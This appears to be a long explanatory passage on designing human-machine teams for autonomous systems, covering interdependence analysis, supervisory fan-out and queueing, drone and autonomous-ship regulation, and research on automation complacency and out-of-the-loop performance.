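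Designers derive three kinds of requirement from the relationships they choose to support. *Observability* means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and of the situation. *Predictability* means that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them. *Directability* means that each can influence what the other does. To judge the find, the commander needs to see the image as well as the score, know that the drone will stay until it gets an answer or warn before it leaves, and be able to order a closer pass. These requirements specify much more of the commander's job than "approves sightings" does. Johnson and colleagues caution designers to aim for enough of each quality, not the maximum, since too much information can also be a problem.

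Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and drive a vehicle. Every command and reply was delayed by at least half a second. DARPA also limited the data teams could send, to encourage them to rely on the robot's autonomy. Johnson's team accepted a penalty for sending more data so that the operator could take part.

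In the hose task, the team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back, but this failed repeatedly. The table indicated that it failed because the robot couldn't check its own grip and playback had removed the operator's chance to check it. The team then had the robot play the sequence one step at a time, with a preview of each movement. The operator could now see a failure coming but not correct it, so a bad grasp still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

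The operator used 50 of these sequences over five competition runs, and half ran without intervention. Eight failed to achieve their purpose, but the team recovered from all eight. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through a convenient on-screen model of the arm. But three of the five runs depended on the older method of moving individual joints, and would have failed if designers had removed it for being seldom used.

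The team finished first of 26, with 52 points against 39 for the runner-up. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the design method helped, because the teams also differed in programming skill, walking software and practice, and the method's inventors were the ones using it. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have built the same features without it. The failed recording is better evidence for the method, because the table showed that a specific check was missing and the repair worked.

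### From abilities to a crew

An interdependence table shows who is able to do a task, not who is allowed to do it. A drone could probably alert the boat by itself, but a fire service might reserve that decision for the incident commander. Designers also need to match authority to responsibility. A drone commander who will have to answer for a missed victim needs access to the images that might show the victim.

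McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) argue in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* that people must be able to stop a system, redirect it or take manual control, because they are ultimately accountable for how it performs. The guide comes from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. It organises advice from the research literature into ten themes, including the three qualities from coactive design, calibrated trust, and directing a person's attention to what matters. McDermott and colleagues wrote it because they thought developers of operational systems rarely used the plentiful guidance that researchers had already published.

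The guide gives three steps for turning general advice into requirements for a particular system: interview experts, sort the interview notes by theme, and write the requirements. It recommends interviewing at least three to five experts for every role, so that one person's experience doesn't dominate. A system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager would need at least nine interviews. A typical interview lasts 90 minutes. Roughly the first 30 cover the mission and the current equipment, and the rest explore how the expert notices anomalies, improvises and keeps track of the wider situation.

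For the drone crew, such an interview might reveal that a firefighter decides whether a shape is a person partly from how it moves with the current. The requirement "show the commander an image" would then become "show at least ten seconds of video before and after the detection", which a programmer can build and a tester can check. The interviews are limited, though, because the experts know the present job and may not anticipate the tasks that the new machine will create.

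Designers need to specify just as precisely what the system does when something fails, especially when a person doesn't answer. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier robot, built by Fong, that asked its user for help when it couldn't tell whether an obstacle was passable. It sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer. If the user didn't reply in time, the robot decided for itself. That may be acceptable when a small robot meets a rock, but the designer of a search drone might instead want an unanswered sighting to stay open by default and go to another member of the crew.

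Staffing and training also depend on the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) suggests that a programme can deal with variation in how much people trust a system by training users, restricting who may become one, or both. Some designs may produce more variation between users than others, and testers can measure this. A fire service that relies on volunteers might therefore prefer a drone that most people use similarly over one that performs very well with a few specialists.

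### Teammate or tool

Many of these methods borrow the language of teams, and researchers disagree about how literally designers should take it. Sparrow and colleagues write that developers need to model the human and machine components of autonomous systems as partners, not tools. Lyons and colleagues give a psychological reason for this. When people can't predict exactly what a machine will do, as with the drone wingman, they have to form a view of its goals and abilities, which they are already good at doing with other people. Users could apply those social habits to a machine that makes its intentions clear.

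An example is the Autonomous Squad Member, a research robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot in a simulated environment. It displays its plans, its reasons and the results it expects. Sparrow and colleagues write that it also displays its interpretation of what the soldiers intend. A soldier can therefore notice a mistaken interpretation before the robot sets off in the wrong direction.

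Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which a route planner recommended diverting a drone. People complied twice as often when it showed them the reason, and their compliance no longer depended on how much they trusted the planner. This suggests that explanations can partly replace general trust, which would help new crews. But compliance is only good when the planner is right, so the doubling alone doesn't show that the teams made better decisions.

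One argument for treating the machine as a tool is that current automated systems, though highly capable, are not yet sophisticated enough to be true teammates. Tokadlı and Dorneich take this view and note that researchers haven't settled which abilities would make a system a teammate. They also found a risk in the human-like features that some designers add. Pilots in their single-pilot study wanted the system to look human-like, which raised their expectations of what it could do. When a system falls short of such expectations, people trust it less and use it less often.

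Accountability is another reason for caution. A human teammate can refuse an order, explain the refusal afterwards and take the blame, but a drone can't take the blame, so the crew has to keep authority over it even if the two cooperate closely. The Department of Defense requires its personnel to remain responsible for AI systems and to be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. Partnership also makes faults harder to find. Sparrow and colleagues describe a person and a machine that choose different plans, each workable, so that the team fails although neither made an obvious mistake.

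Designers don't have to settle the whole dispute, because the useful part of the teammate idea is specific behaviour. A drone that warns before it leaves, explains an alert and accepts a correction is both a better partner and a better tool. A face or a friendly voice adds none of these abilities and may lead the commander to expect some that the drone lacks. The evidence favours building cooperative behaviour first and adding human-like features sparingly.

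### The concept of operations as part of the design

Sparrow and colleagues describe a traditional sequence in which the US military designs a system to meet performance targets, builds a prototype and then trains operators to use it. They argue that this is unlikely to work for systems that perceive, reason or choose actions with some autonomy. The whole team's performance depends on details of how and when people and machines interact, and engineers set many of those details in software. The concept of operations (CONOPS), they write, "will now be in part a feature of design."

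The choice of a detection threshold can determine what the operator has to do. Sparrow and colleagues discuss two crashes in which Tesla cars using Autopilot ran into stationary fire engines. Radar on a moving car produces many false alarms from stationary objects, and a car that braked for all of them would be dangerous. By their account, the designers had the system ignore these signals and left the driver to watch for real obstacles. This required the driver to stay alert for long periods with almost nothing to do, which people do badly.

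Sparrow and colleagues wrote before investigators had finished their work, so their explanation of the crashes was provisional, but their wider point doesn't depend on it. Any detector that produces fewer false alarms at the same level of skill will miss more real objects, and designers have to decide who will deal with each kind of error. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that, until both kinds become rare enough, the best design will not generally be the one with the smallest human role. On the river, a high threshold would spare the commander many false alerts, but somebody else would have to look for the people the drone misses.

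If the concept is part of the design, developers have to test it while they can still change the design. Sparrow and colleagues call for early experiments with real operators or people very like them. Engineers who know the software are poor substitutes because they already know, for example, what a drone will do when its battery runs low.

In an experiment by Chen and Barnes, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from a planning program called RoboLeader. One group learned only that the program recommended a new route. A second group also learned the reason, such as dense fog, and a third learned both the reason and the age of the information. The second group worked with the program most efficiently. The first group lacked a basis for deciding, while the third became overloaded and relied on the program too much.

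The experiment shows why an interface needs a trial even when every item on it seems sensible. A designer might easily have expected the age of a fog report to help, since old reports are less reliable. But a reason without a time may not be best for all systems. A drone commander deciding where to send a boat may badly need the time of a sighting, because the current carries people downstream.

### Does any theory guide the choice?

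Designers need early experiments partly because they have little other guidance. In 2018 Sparrow and colleagues wrote that no theoretical basis existed for designing the interfaces and concepts of operations that connect people with autonomous systems. There was much research on human-machine interfaces, but they found little that dealt with substantial autonomy.

Fitts and colleagues had already called for a research programme to supply the performance data needed to compare people and machines fairly. In their reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning return to that call and discuss the gap that remains. They agree with Kaber that models of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what happens in real life. They welcome models that include teamwork and trust, though these are more a direction for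 research than a finished replacement.

Official guidance has since adopted much of the IDA argument. The Department of Defense states that a system's design restricts how people can use it. Developers of machine-learning systems keep revising their models, so what the department calls the "concept of employment" may have to change too. The department wants testers to join this work early and to examine the person and machine together. It recommends measuring how far the two share a view of the situation, how well they cooperate, and how they divide tasks and resources. If a person has to act as the safety monitor, testers should measure delays in the information that person receives, and monitoring has to remain effective when the person is overworked, tired or bored.

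This is an improvement on training the operators at the end, but it tells developers how to compare divisions of work, not which one to choose. Civilian guidance is similar. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from an aviation research project, urges designers to consider coordination between operators and AI tools as early as possible. The requirements that Tokadlı and Dorneich compiled give developers a list of abilities to aim for, but the researchers say it still needs verification and validation.

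A theory that answered the IDA complaint would let designers predict results before they built anything. From the drone's error rates, the number of alerts per hour and the commander's other duties, they could work out whether having the commander approve every sighting would save more people than having the commander review only the doubtful ones. Existing research can rule out some poor choices, such as a job that requires hours of watching for a rare event, but it helps much less in choosing between two reasonable designs, so the complaint still largely holds. The developers of the river drone would have to build rough versions of both designs and try them with firefighters on stretches of water that contain both people and logs.

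## How many machines can one person supervise?

Every sighting a drone commander has to approve takes time away from the other drones. The number of machines one person can supervise therefore depends partly on how work is divided between person and machine. Researchers call this number fan-out and have a short formula for it, which tends to overestimate it by assuming that machines never have to wait for help.

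### The fan-out formula

Fan-out (FO) is the number of machines that one person can control effectively. The formula for it, first proposed for ground robots, uses two measurements. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the person then needs to restore that performance, including finding out what is wrong, deciding what to do and giving the command.

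Suppose a search drone can work alone for 150 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the commander's attention. During those 150 seconds, the commander can attend to five other drones for 30 seconds each. With the first drone, that makes six:

FO = NT / IT + 1 = 150 / 30 + 1 = 6

Either doubling the neglect time to 300 seconds or halving the interaction time to 15 seconds would allow one person to supervise eleven drones. The longer neglect time probably requires a more capable drone, while a better display might be enough to shorten the interaction. Robotaxi companies with remote staff can do the same arithmetic, as can air forces that want pilots to command drone wingmen.

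Six drones would occupy the commander completely. Six 30-second interactions fill the 180-second cycle, so the drones would have to need attention in perfect rotation, and the commander would have no time to talk to the boat crew. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse.

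### Waiting for attention

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time (WT) to the formula. This is the time a machine spends below the acceptable level before the person starts to deal with it. If each drone waits 20 seconds on average, the answer falls from six to four:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1 = 150 / (30 + 20) + 1 = 4

A machine may have to wait in a queue because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. When two drones need help at once, one has to wait until the operator has finished with the other. A machine may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs help. This can happen when the operator is overloaded or bored.

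A drone may wait because the commander hasn't noticed that it has stopped, or because the commander is busy with another drone. If the commander takes 20 seconds to notice, that time is lost, and a 30-second call in effect takes 50. While a drone waits in a queue, the commander is doing useful work on another one. The formula treats both kinds of waiting alike, so it errs on the low side when drones queue. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more conservative upper limit, not as a prediction of how many machines a person will manage.

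Waiting time also depends on the number of machines, so a designer can't measure it with two drones and apply the result to six. The table shows results from a standard queueing model for the drones in the example. The model assumes that the drones call independently and that both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 150 and 30 seconds. The last column is a separate calculation for when all the drones call at once and each needs exactly 30 seconds.

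| Drones | Share of time the commander is busy | Average wait per call | Longest wait if all call at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 47% | 11 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 4 | 60% | 19 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 5 | 72% | 30 seconds | 120 seconds |
| 6 | 81% | 43 seconds | 150 seconds |

With six drones, each call waits 43 seconds on average, even though the commander is free for almost a fifth of the time. The commander can supervise at most four drones and stay below the 70% mark. The model doesn't include lapses of awareness, so real waits would probably be longer.

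### When every machine calls at once

The fan-out formula assumes that the machines are alike and work independently. Search drones over the same river are not independent, because a fog bank, a broken radio relay or a faulty software update can affect all of them within seconds. If they all needed the operator at once, the sixth drone would wait two and a half minutes for attention.

Such an event also changes the inputs to the formula. Suppose fog makes the vision model unreliable, which cuts the neglect time to 60 seconds, and makes the images harder to judge, which doubles the interaction time to 60 seconds. Fan-out then drops from six to two, even without any waiting. A fire service that had assigned six drones to one commander based on normal conditions would be four over the limit.

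Designers can make waiting less dangerous by programming a drone to hold its position until someone answers, though the delay can still hurt the search. Cummings and Mitchell note that developers can program most vehicles to follow a contingency plan when nobody attends to them, but warn that the mission is still likely to suffer if waits grow unexpectedly.

Machines that learn from one another can also acquire the same fault. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on connected humanoid robots, lists the spread of unsafe knowledge through a fleet among the risks that networking adds. For example, if one factory robot learned a bad way to lift a part and the others copied it overnight, a supervisor might face the same problem at every workstation the next morning.

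### Four drones in a simulator

Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, with various levels of autonomy. To test how much waiting matters, they ran an experiment with 12 people. Nine were officer trainees or serving officers, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in service.

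Each participant supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones launched with a complete plan, which the participant had to revise when threats or targets changed, while also answering questions from a simulated superior. After at least 90 minutes of training, everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with thirteen.

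The researchers gave participants one of four scheduling aids, with three people using each:

| Aid | What it did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the drones' schedules in a text table |
| Passive | Displayed the same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested changes to avoid them |
| Superactive | Used the timeline, but armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

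The superactive aid corresponds to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

Lost awareness caused the most waiting, 63% of the total in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues and 82 seconds for the interactions themselves, when a drone also waits while the person thinks. In typical cases, a drone circled because its supervisor had forgotten to fire, or flew into a threat area while nobody redirected it.

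When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the busier session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% with the superactive aid and by up to 67% with the others. The superactive aid's automatic firing had removed some of the work, but participants still failed to notice when a drone needed a new plan.

Participants using the active aid became absorbed in removing the busy periods it predicted and lost track of the drones, although the researchers had expected the aid to keep them engaged and therefore aware. Following a suggestion resolved one conflict but sometimes created another, so there was often something left to improve. Meanwhile, long queues formed late in the busier session. A designer who added such an aid to increase fan-out could reduce it.

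Only three people used each aid, and the overall difference in lost awareness between the four aids was not statistically significant, so the comparison between them is weak evidence. The researchers also inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so they may have counted a participant as unaware who had noticed a problem and was thinking about it, which would inflate the figure. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so events came more often than they would on a real strike. The importance of lost awareness is better supported than the exact percentages, because it was the largest source of waiting in both sessions.

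Cummings and Mitchell could not isolate one further delay, the time a person needs to recall what a drone was doing after dealing with a different one, so they counted it as part of interaction time. A formula with three averages can't represent many such details. In the same year, Crandall and Cummings (2008) turned to detailed computer models of the person and the vehicles together in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*.

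### Five robots in the field

In field trials, operators also have to deal with terrain, unreliable communications and broken hardware. In *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026), one operator supervised five robots of different types outdoors, in an exercise that imitated prospecting on the Moon.

Oberacker and colleagues designed their software to reduce how often a robot needs the operator. It represents every objective as a point of interest, which combines a location with a required result, such as a map of the area or an analysis of a rock. The software assigns each point to a robot with suitable abilities, and the robot works out its own steps. The operator can let the team find and divide up tasks by itself, specify tasks for the robots, or drive a robot directly. The researchers aimed to keep the team in the first mode for as long as possible.

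One robot failed completely during the mission, but the team still finished 82.3% of its tasks, with an "autonomy ratio" of 86% and an operator workload of 78.2%. A machine that never recovers would need endless interaction under the fan-out formula, but other robots in this system can take on the failed robot's tasks if they have the right instruments, so a breakdown takes up less of the operator's time.

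Oberacker and colleagues treat a workload of 78.2% as low. If that figure is the share of time the operator was busy, it is above the 70% at which performance declined in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. If an autonomy ratio of 86% means that each robot needed a person for 14% of the time, the basic formula would allow seven robots. But two more robots would have needed another 28% of the operator's time, and a workload of 78.2% would leave only about 22%. The trial shows that one person can run a team of five under these conditions, but it had only one operator, so it can't show how much the result depended on that person's skill.

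The number of machines is also a poor measure of the supervisor's workload when the machines differ. Oberacker and colleagues report that the largest team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition to explore caves and tunnels, had up to 12 robots. The competing robots carried largely similar sensors. In earlier exercises that imitated space missions, teams had only two or three robots and carried specialised scientific instruments. People had to supervise the measurements and interpret the results, so each new type of task added work even if the number of robots stayed the same. Demonstrations with dozens or hundreds of drones typically use identical aircraft and sensors.

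### Drone flights beyond the line of sight

Regulators have to use this research to define jobs and legal duties. In the United States, the current rule for small drones, Part 107, places all responsibility on an individual, even one who flies for a company. Companies therefore had to put waivers for company-wide operations in one person's name (DRONELIFE, 2025). That arrangement works better for a pilot watching one drone than for a control room running a fleet.

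In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a separate rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight, where nobody has to be able to see the drone. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule as a way for qualified companies to fly such missions without a waiver for each case. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the drones would fly no higher than 400 feet, from designated sites with controlled access, and the FAA would have to approve each area of operation.

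The FAA's proposal uses "operator" for the company that runs the flights. The company would apply for a permit for less risky work, such as surveying, or for a certificate, which involves more oversight. It would also have to design its own training, keep records and make sure that staff are fit for duty, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). The people who do the work have other titles, including operations supervisor and flight coordinator, according to *Part 108*, a commentary from the drone-training business Drone U. Drone U supports attaching credentials to these roles and authorising the organisation, instead of certifying each pilot.

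How many drones a flight coordinator can safely supervise depends partly on what the coordinator has to do when automation fails. Drone U wants pilots or supervisors to keep the authority to override a drone manually in degraded conditions. This is a sensible safeguard for the drone in trouble, but a coordinator who flies one drone by hand for ten minutes isn't watching the others. A company that relies on manual override needs a second person to watch the rest of the fleet, or drones that can fly safely without supervision for that long.

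Right-of-way rules also affect the workload. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to these drones in some circumstances, but not, for example, near airports. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the FAA reopened public comment on this provision in January 2026 and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. If the drones can't reliably avoid other aircraft on their own, coordinators will have to step in more often and will be able to supervise fewer drones.

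The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, and it was still there on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for issuing it. Its contents were not yet public when the FAA filed it (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), so the roles may differ from those in the proposal.

### Ships and their masters

Agreement came sooner in shipping, though only on a voluntary code. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

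IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* sets no fixed number of ships per person at a remote operations centre, which it defines as a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. A centre that runs several ships needs a separate document for each one, stating the minimum staff required. It also needs a master plan for watches and other tasks, and every national administration that issued one of the staffing documents must approve the plan. Staffing must be sufficient for emergencies and equipment failures as well as normal operation.

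Under the code, adding a ship may also change the whole arrangement. An administration that has approved a centre's operators to control one ship may need to review the assumptions behind that approval before the centre adds a second. This fits the queueing results, in which each additional machine lengthens the wait for all the others.

Several provisions on alerts deal with simultaneous problems:

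- A workstation that shows alerts from several ships must be able to sort them by ship and pass the alerts for selected ships to another workstation.
- An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm.
- In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over.

Together, these provisions let a centre share attention between ships in quiet periods and give one ship its own crew when something goes wrong. That works only if the centre has enough people on hand. If a storm disables three ships at once, the centre needs three such crews.

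Every ship must have a human master who is responsible for it, whatever the machine is doing. The master may work from a remote centre if nobody is on board, but must otherwise be on the ship. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. This rule does not limit how many ships one master may be responsible for. A master ashore who was responsible for several ships would still need the means to intervene in each one, and enough time and information to understand its situation before taking responsibility.

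*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, argues that a draft of the code left unclear whether people had to carry out remote operation or whether systems on the ship and ashore could do it on their own. The adopted code partly resolves this by defining a remote operator as "a qualified person", but it defines remote operation as operation from outside the ship, without mentioning a person.

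Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those that international rules require of seafarers, plus training in remote operation. They must always be ready to take over from the autonomous functions, which is hard after watching several ships all night without incident. Under the code, companies should design watch duties that keep people attentive, but it does not specify how.

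## What happens to people whose work becomes monitoring?

Staying attentive through an uneventful night watch is hard. People who watch a machine instead of doing the work themselves also get out of practice, yet they still have to take over when the machine can't handle a situation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, developed this observation into an argument that researchers still test and dispute. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

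### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Designers automate partly because they consider operators unreliable. They automate what they can, and one of the tasks left for the operator is to take over when the automatic system fails. The operator they considered unreliable therefore has to handle the situations they could not design the system to handle.

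Taking over from automation requires more skill than usual, because something is probably wrong with the process and routine actions won't fix it. But the operator has had less practice than someone who runs the process by hand every day. Bainbridge describes how operators move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature. Experienced operators make few adjustments, and the process settles quickly. With beginners, it swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may control the process like a beginner again, and will then find it hard to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections.

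Operators' knowledge fades as well. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would have no chance to acquire.

Operators quickly lose opportunities to practice as machines improve. Suppose an operator supervises 50 tasks a day and takes over whenever the machine fails.

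| Failure rate | Average time between failures | Failures in a year of 220 working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 tasks | 2 working days | 110 |
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | 20 working days | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 200 working days | About 1 |

These are averages, so if failures occur at random, about a third of the people supervising the most reliable machine will see none in a year. If that machine fails in four equally common ways, an operator will see each one about once in 800 working days, or every three and a half years.

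The more reliable machine may still be safer. Suppose operators who get regular practice mishandle 5% of failures, while those who don't mishandle half. Over 10,000 tasks, a machine that fails once in 100 produces 100 failures, of which operators mishandle five. A machine that fails once in 10,000 produces one failure, which the operator has an even chance of mishandling. On average, bad outcomes fall by nine tenths, even though the operator is ten times as likely to mishandle any given failure. The less reliable machine could be safer if the remaining failures are much more serious than the ones the designers removed.

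It also matters whether somebody can stop the machine. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is cheap and simple, and a search drone that can land on a gravel bank may need little more. An airliner, however, has to stay in the air while the crew works out what is wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the plant.

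Monitoring affects operators' wellbeing as well as their performance. Bainbridge considered it one of the worst types of job when operators aren't confident they could take over, because it is boring and carries a lot of responsibility. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual. She also cited a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues, in which operators who could control their process well and had coherent information about it tended to report less stress and better health. These correlations don't show that better controls would make anyone healthier, but they suggest that removing tasks to spare the operator may not make the job less stressful.

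### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies as showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A watch officer on an eight-hour shift would reach that limit within the first hour. An alarm therefore has to detect the rare event, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they are.

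*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a 1987 crash at Detroit in which a Northwest Airlines crew relied on an automatic warning system and didn't check the settings of the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. The crew began take-off with them in the wrong position, the warning system failed, and all but one of the people on board died.

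Automation can also conceal a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot kept correcting with the rudder, so the pilot didn't notice until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge had warned of this effect and wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual movements in what they control, and to fail obviously. People's performance often declines gradually, which gives their colleagues time to notice, but gradual failure in a machine makes the fault harder to spot.

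Over-reliance differs from wandering attention. An alert operator may still not check the machine because it has always been right. According to Kaber and Endsley, this usually happens with highly reliable automation. Not checking is sensible up to a point. If a drone's vision model has been right about 500 sightings in a row, a commander who studies every image for a minute is taking time away from the boat crew. But not checking becomes risky when conditions change. The 500 correct sightings may all have been in summer, in which case they provide little evidence of how the model performs in snow.

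Even an attentive operator may be unable to check the machine's decisions. Bainbridge points out that if engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The person can't verify the decision as it happens and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. And if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should decide when the two disagree. Sparrow and colleagues similarly warned in 2018 that machines may sometimes decide too quickly, or too far away, for adequate human oversight.

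Wilson and colleagues extend this doubt to software that helps make decisions about people. They quote Green, who calls it an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that combining people with AI improved performance when the task was to create something but worsened it when the task was to make a decision. Approving a machine's proposals is a decision task, so the losses may extend to supervisors. But the review covers a wide range of decision systems, and most supervisors of drones or ships work under different conditions from a clerk reviewing loan applications.

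Monitoring doesn't always have these effects. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings from cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In some studies, drivers' workload moved away from the level at which people work well, while in others it was about the same as in manual driving. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often, but this evidence is mixed too. One possible reason is that a busy road gives the driver things to look at, whereas Mackworth's limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a job closer to watching one of those displays.

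### Out of the loop

Human-factors researchers use "out of the loop" more broadly than an operator's formal position suggests. A drone commander who must approve every action is formally in the loop, but Kaber and Endsley would call this out-of-the-loop performance because the commander only accepts or rejects what a computer proposes and has no direct control. They expect such a person to notice problems later, understand them less well and be worse at fixing them by hand.

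Bainbridge attributes part of this to what operators keep in mind. Manual operators remember the results of their recent predictions and decisions, which they can use in later ones, and pay less attention to raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up. Some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a machine in 20 seconds doesn't have time to do this.

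Experiments in the 1990s tested the idea directly. In one, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. After the system failed, they took longer to decide, and the delays were associated with lower situation awareness. Their awareness depended considerably on how much control they had kept. The most likely cause of the lower awareness was that they had begun to receive answers passively instead of working them out.

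Kaber and Endsley then compared ten levels of automation, using a game in place of a real control room. Thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The game rewarded them for boxes they eliminated and penalised them for boxes that reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate all the boxes, so a good strategy mattered. Depending on the level, the computer helped to monitor the screen, generate strategies, select one or carry it out.

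Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation switched off three times, at random moments, and the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the game three times and tested the three levels of situation awareness by asking what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer only helped carry it out. Performance fell when student and computer generated strategies together, which Kaber and Endsley suggest may have been due to overload. Whether the student, the computer or both selected the strategy made no significant difference. More boxes reached the centre under fully manual control than at any other level of automation.

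This supports having the machine execute and the person plan, at least while everything works. It is weaker evidence about real monitoring jobs, because ten minutes is too short for Mackworth's half-hour limit to matter and a student who learned the game that day has no long-practiced skill to lose.

### The harder they fall

*From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum": the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less aware its operators are and the less likely they are to be able to take over. Researchers had already looked for this pattern across many experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis and named it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate it with software that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. The more automated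 the software, the faster and more accurate surgeons should be while it works, and the worse they should perform when it fails.

The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree depends on which of the functions distinguished by Parasuraman and colleagues a system automates, and on the level of automation within each function. For example, a system has a higher degree of automation if it helps with deciding as well as analysing, or does more of the deciding.

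Many of the original papers didn't report the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
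| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the participants | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the workload result is weak and the individual experiments varied a lot. In two experiments, workload rose steeply with more automation. The correlations also measure only how consistent the pattern was. A value of −0.34 could come from delays of half a second or half a minute, a difference that would matter a great deal to a fire service.

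The pattern was much stronger in six experiments in which automation moved from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose what to do. For a search drone, this is the step from marking possible victims on the screen to recommending which one to track. The correlation with performance after takeover was −0.90, but this figure appears to rest on only two experiments that measured takeover, so it is more useful as a hypothesis than as a design rule.

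The researchers concluded that no intermediate level of automation gives the benefits without the drawbacks. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if a return to manual control is a serious concern. That is more cautious than the earlier advice simply to prefer intermediate levels. Other human-factors specialists reject intermediate levels. They think dividing a task between person and machine causes the problems, so they would leave it with the person until the machine can take it over completely.

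### What licensed crews did

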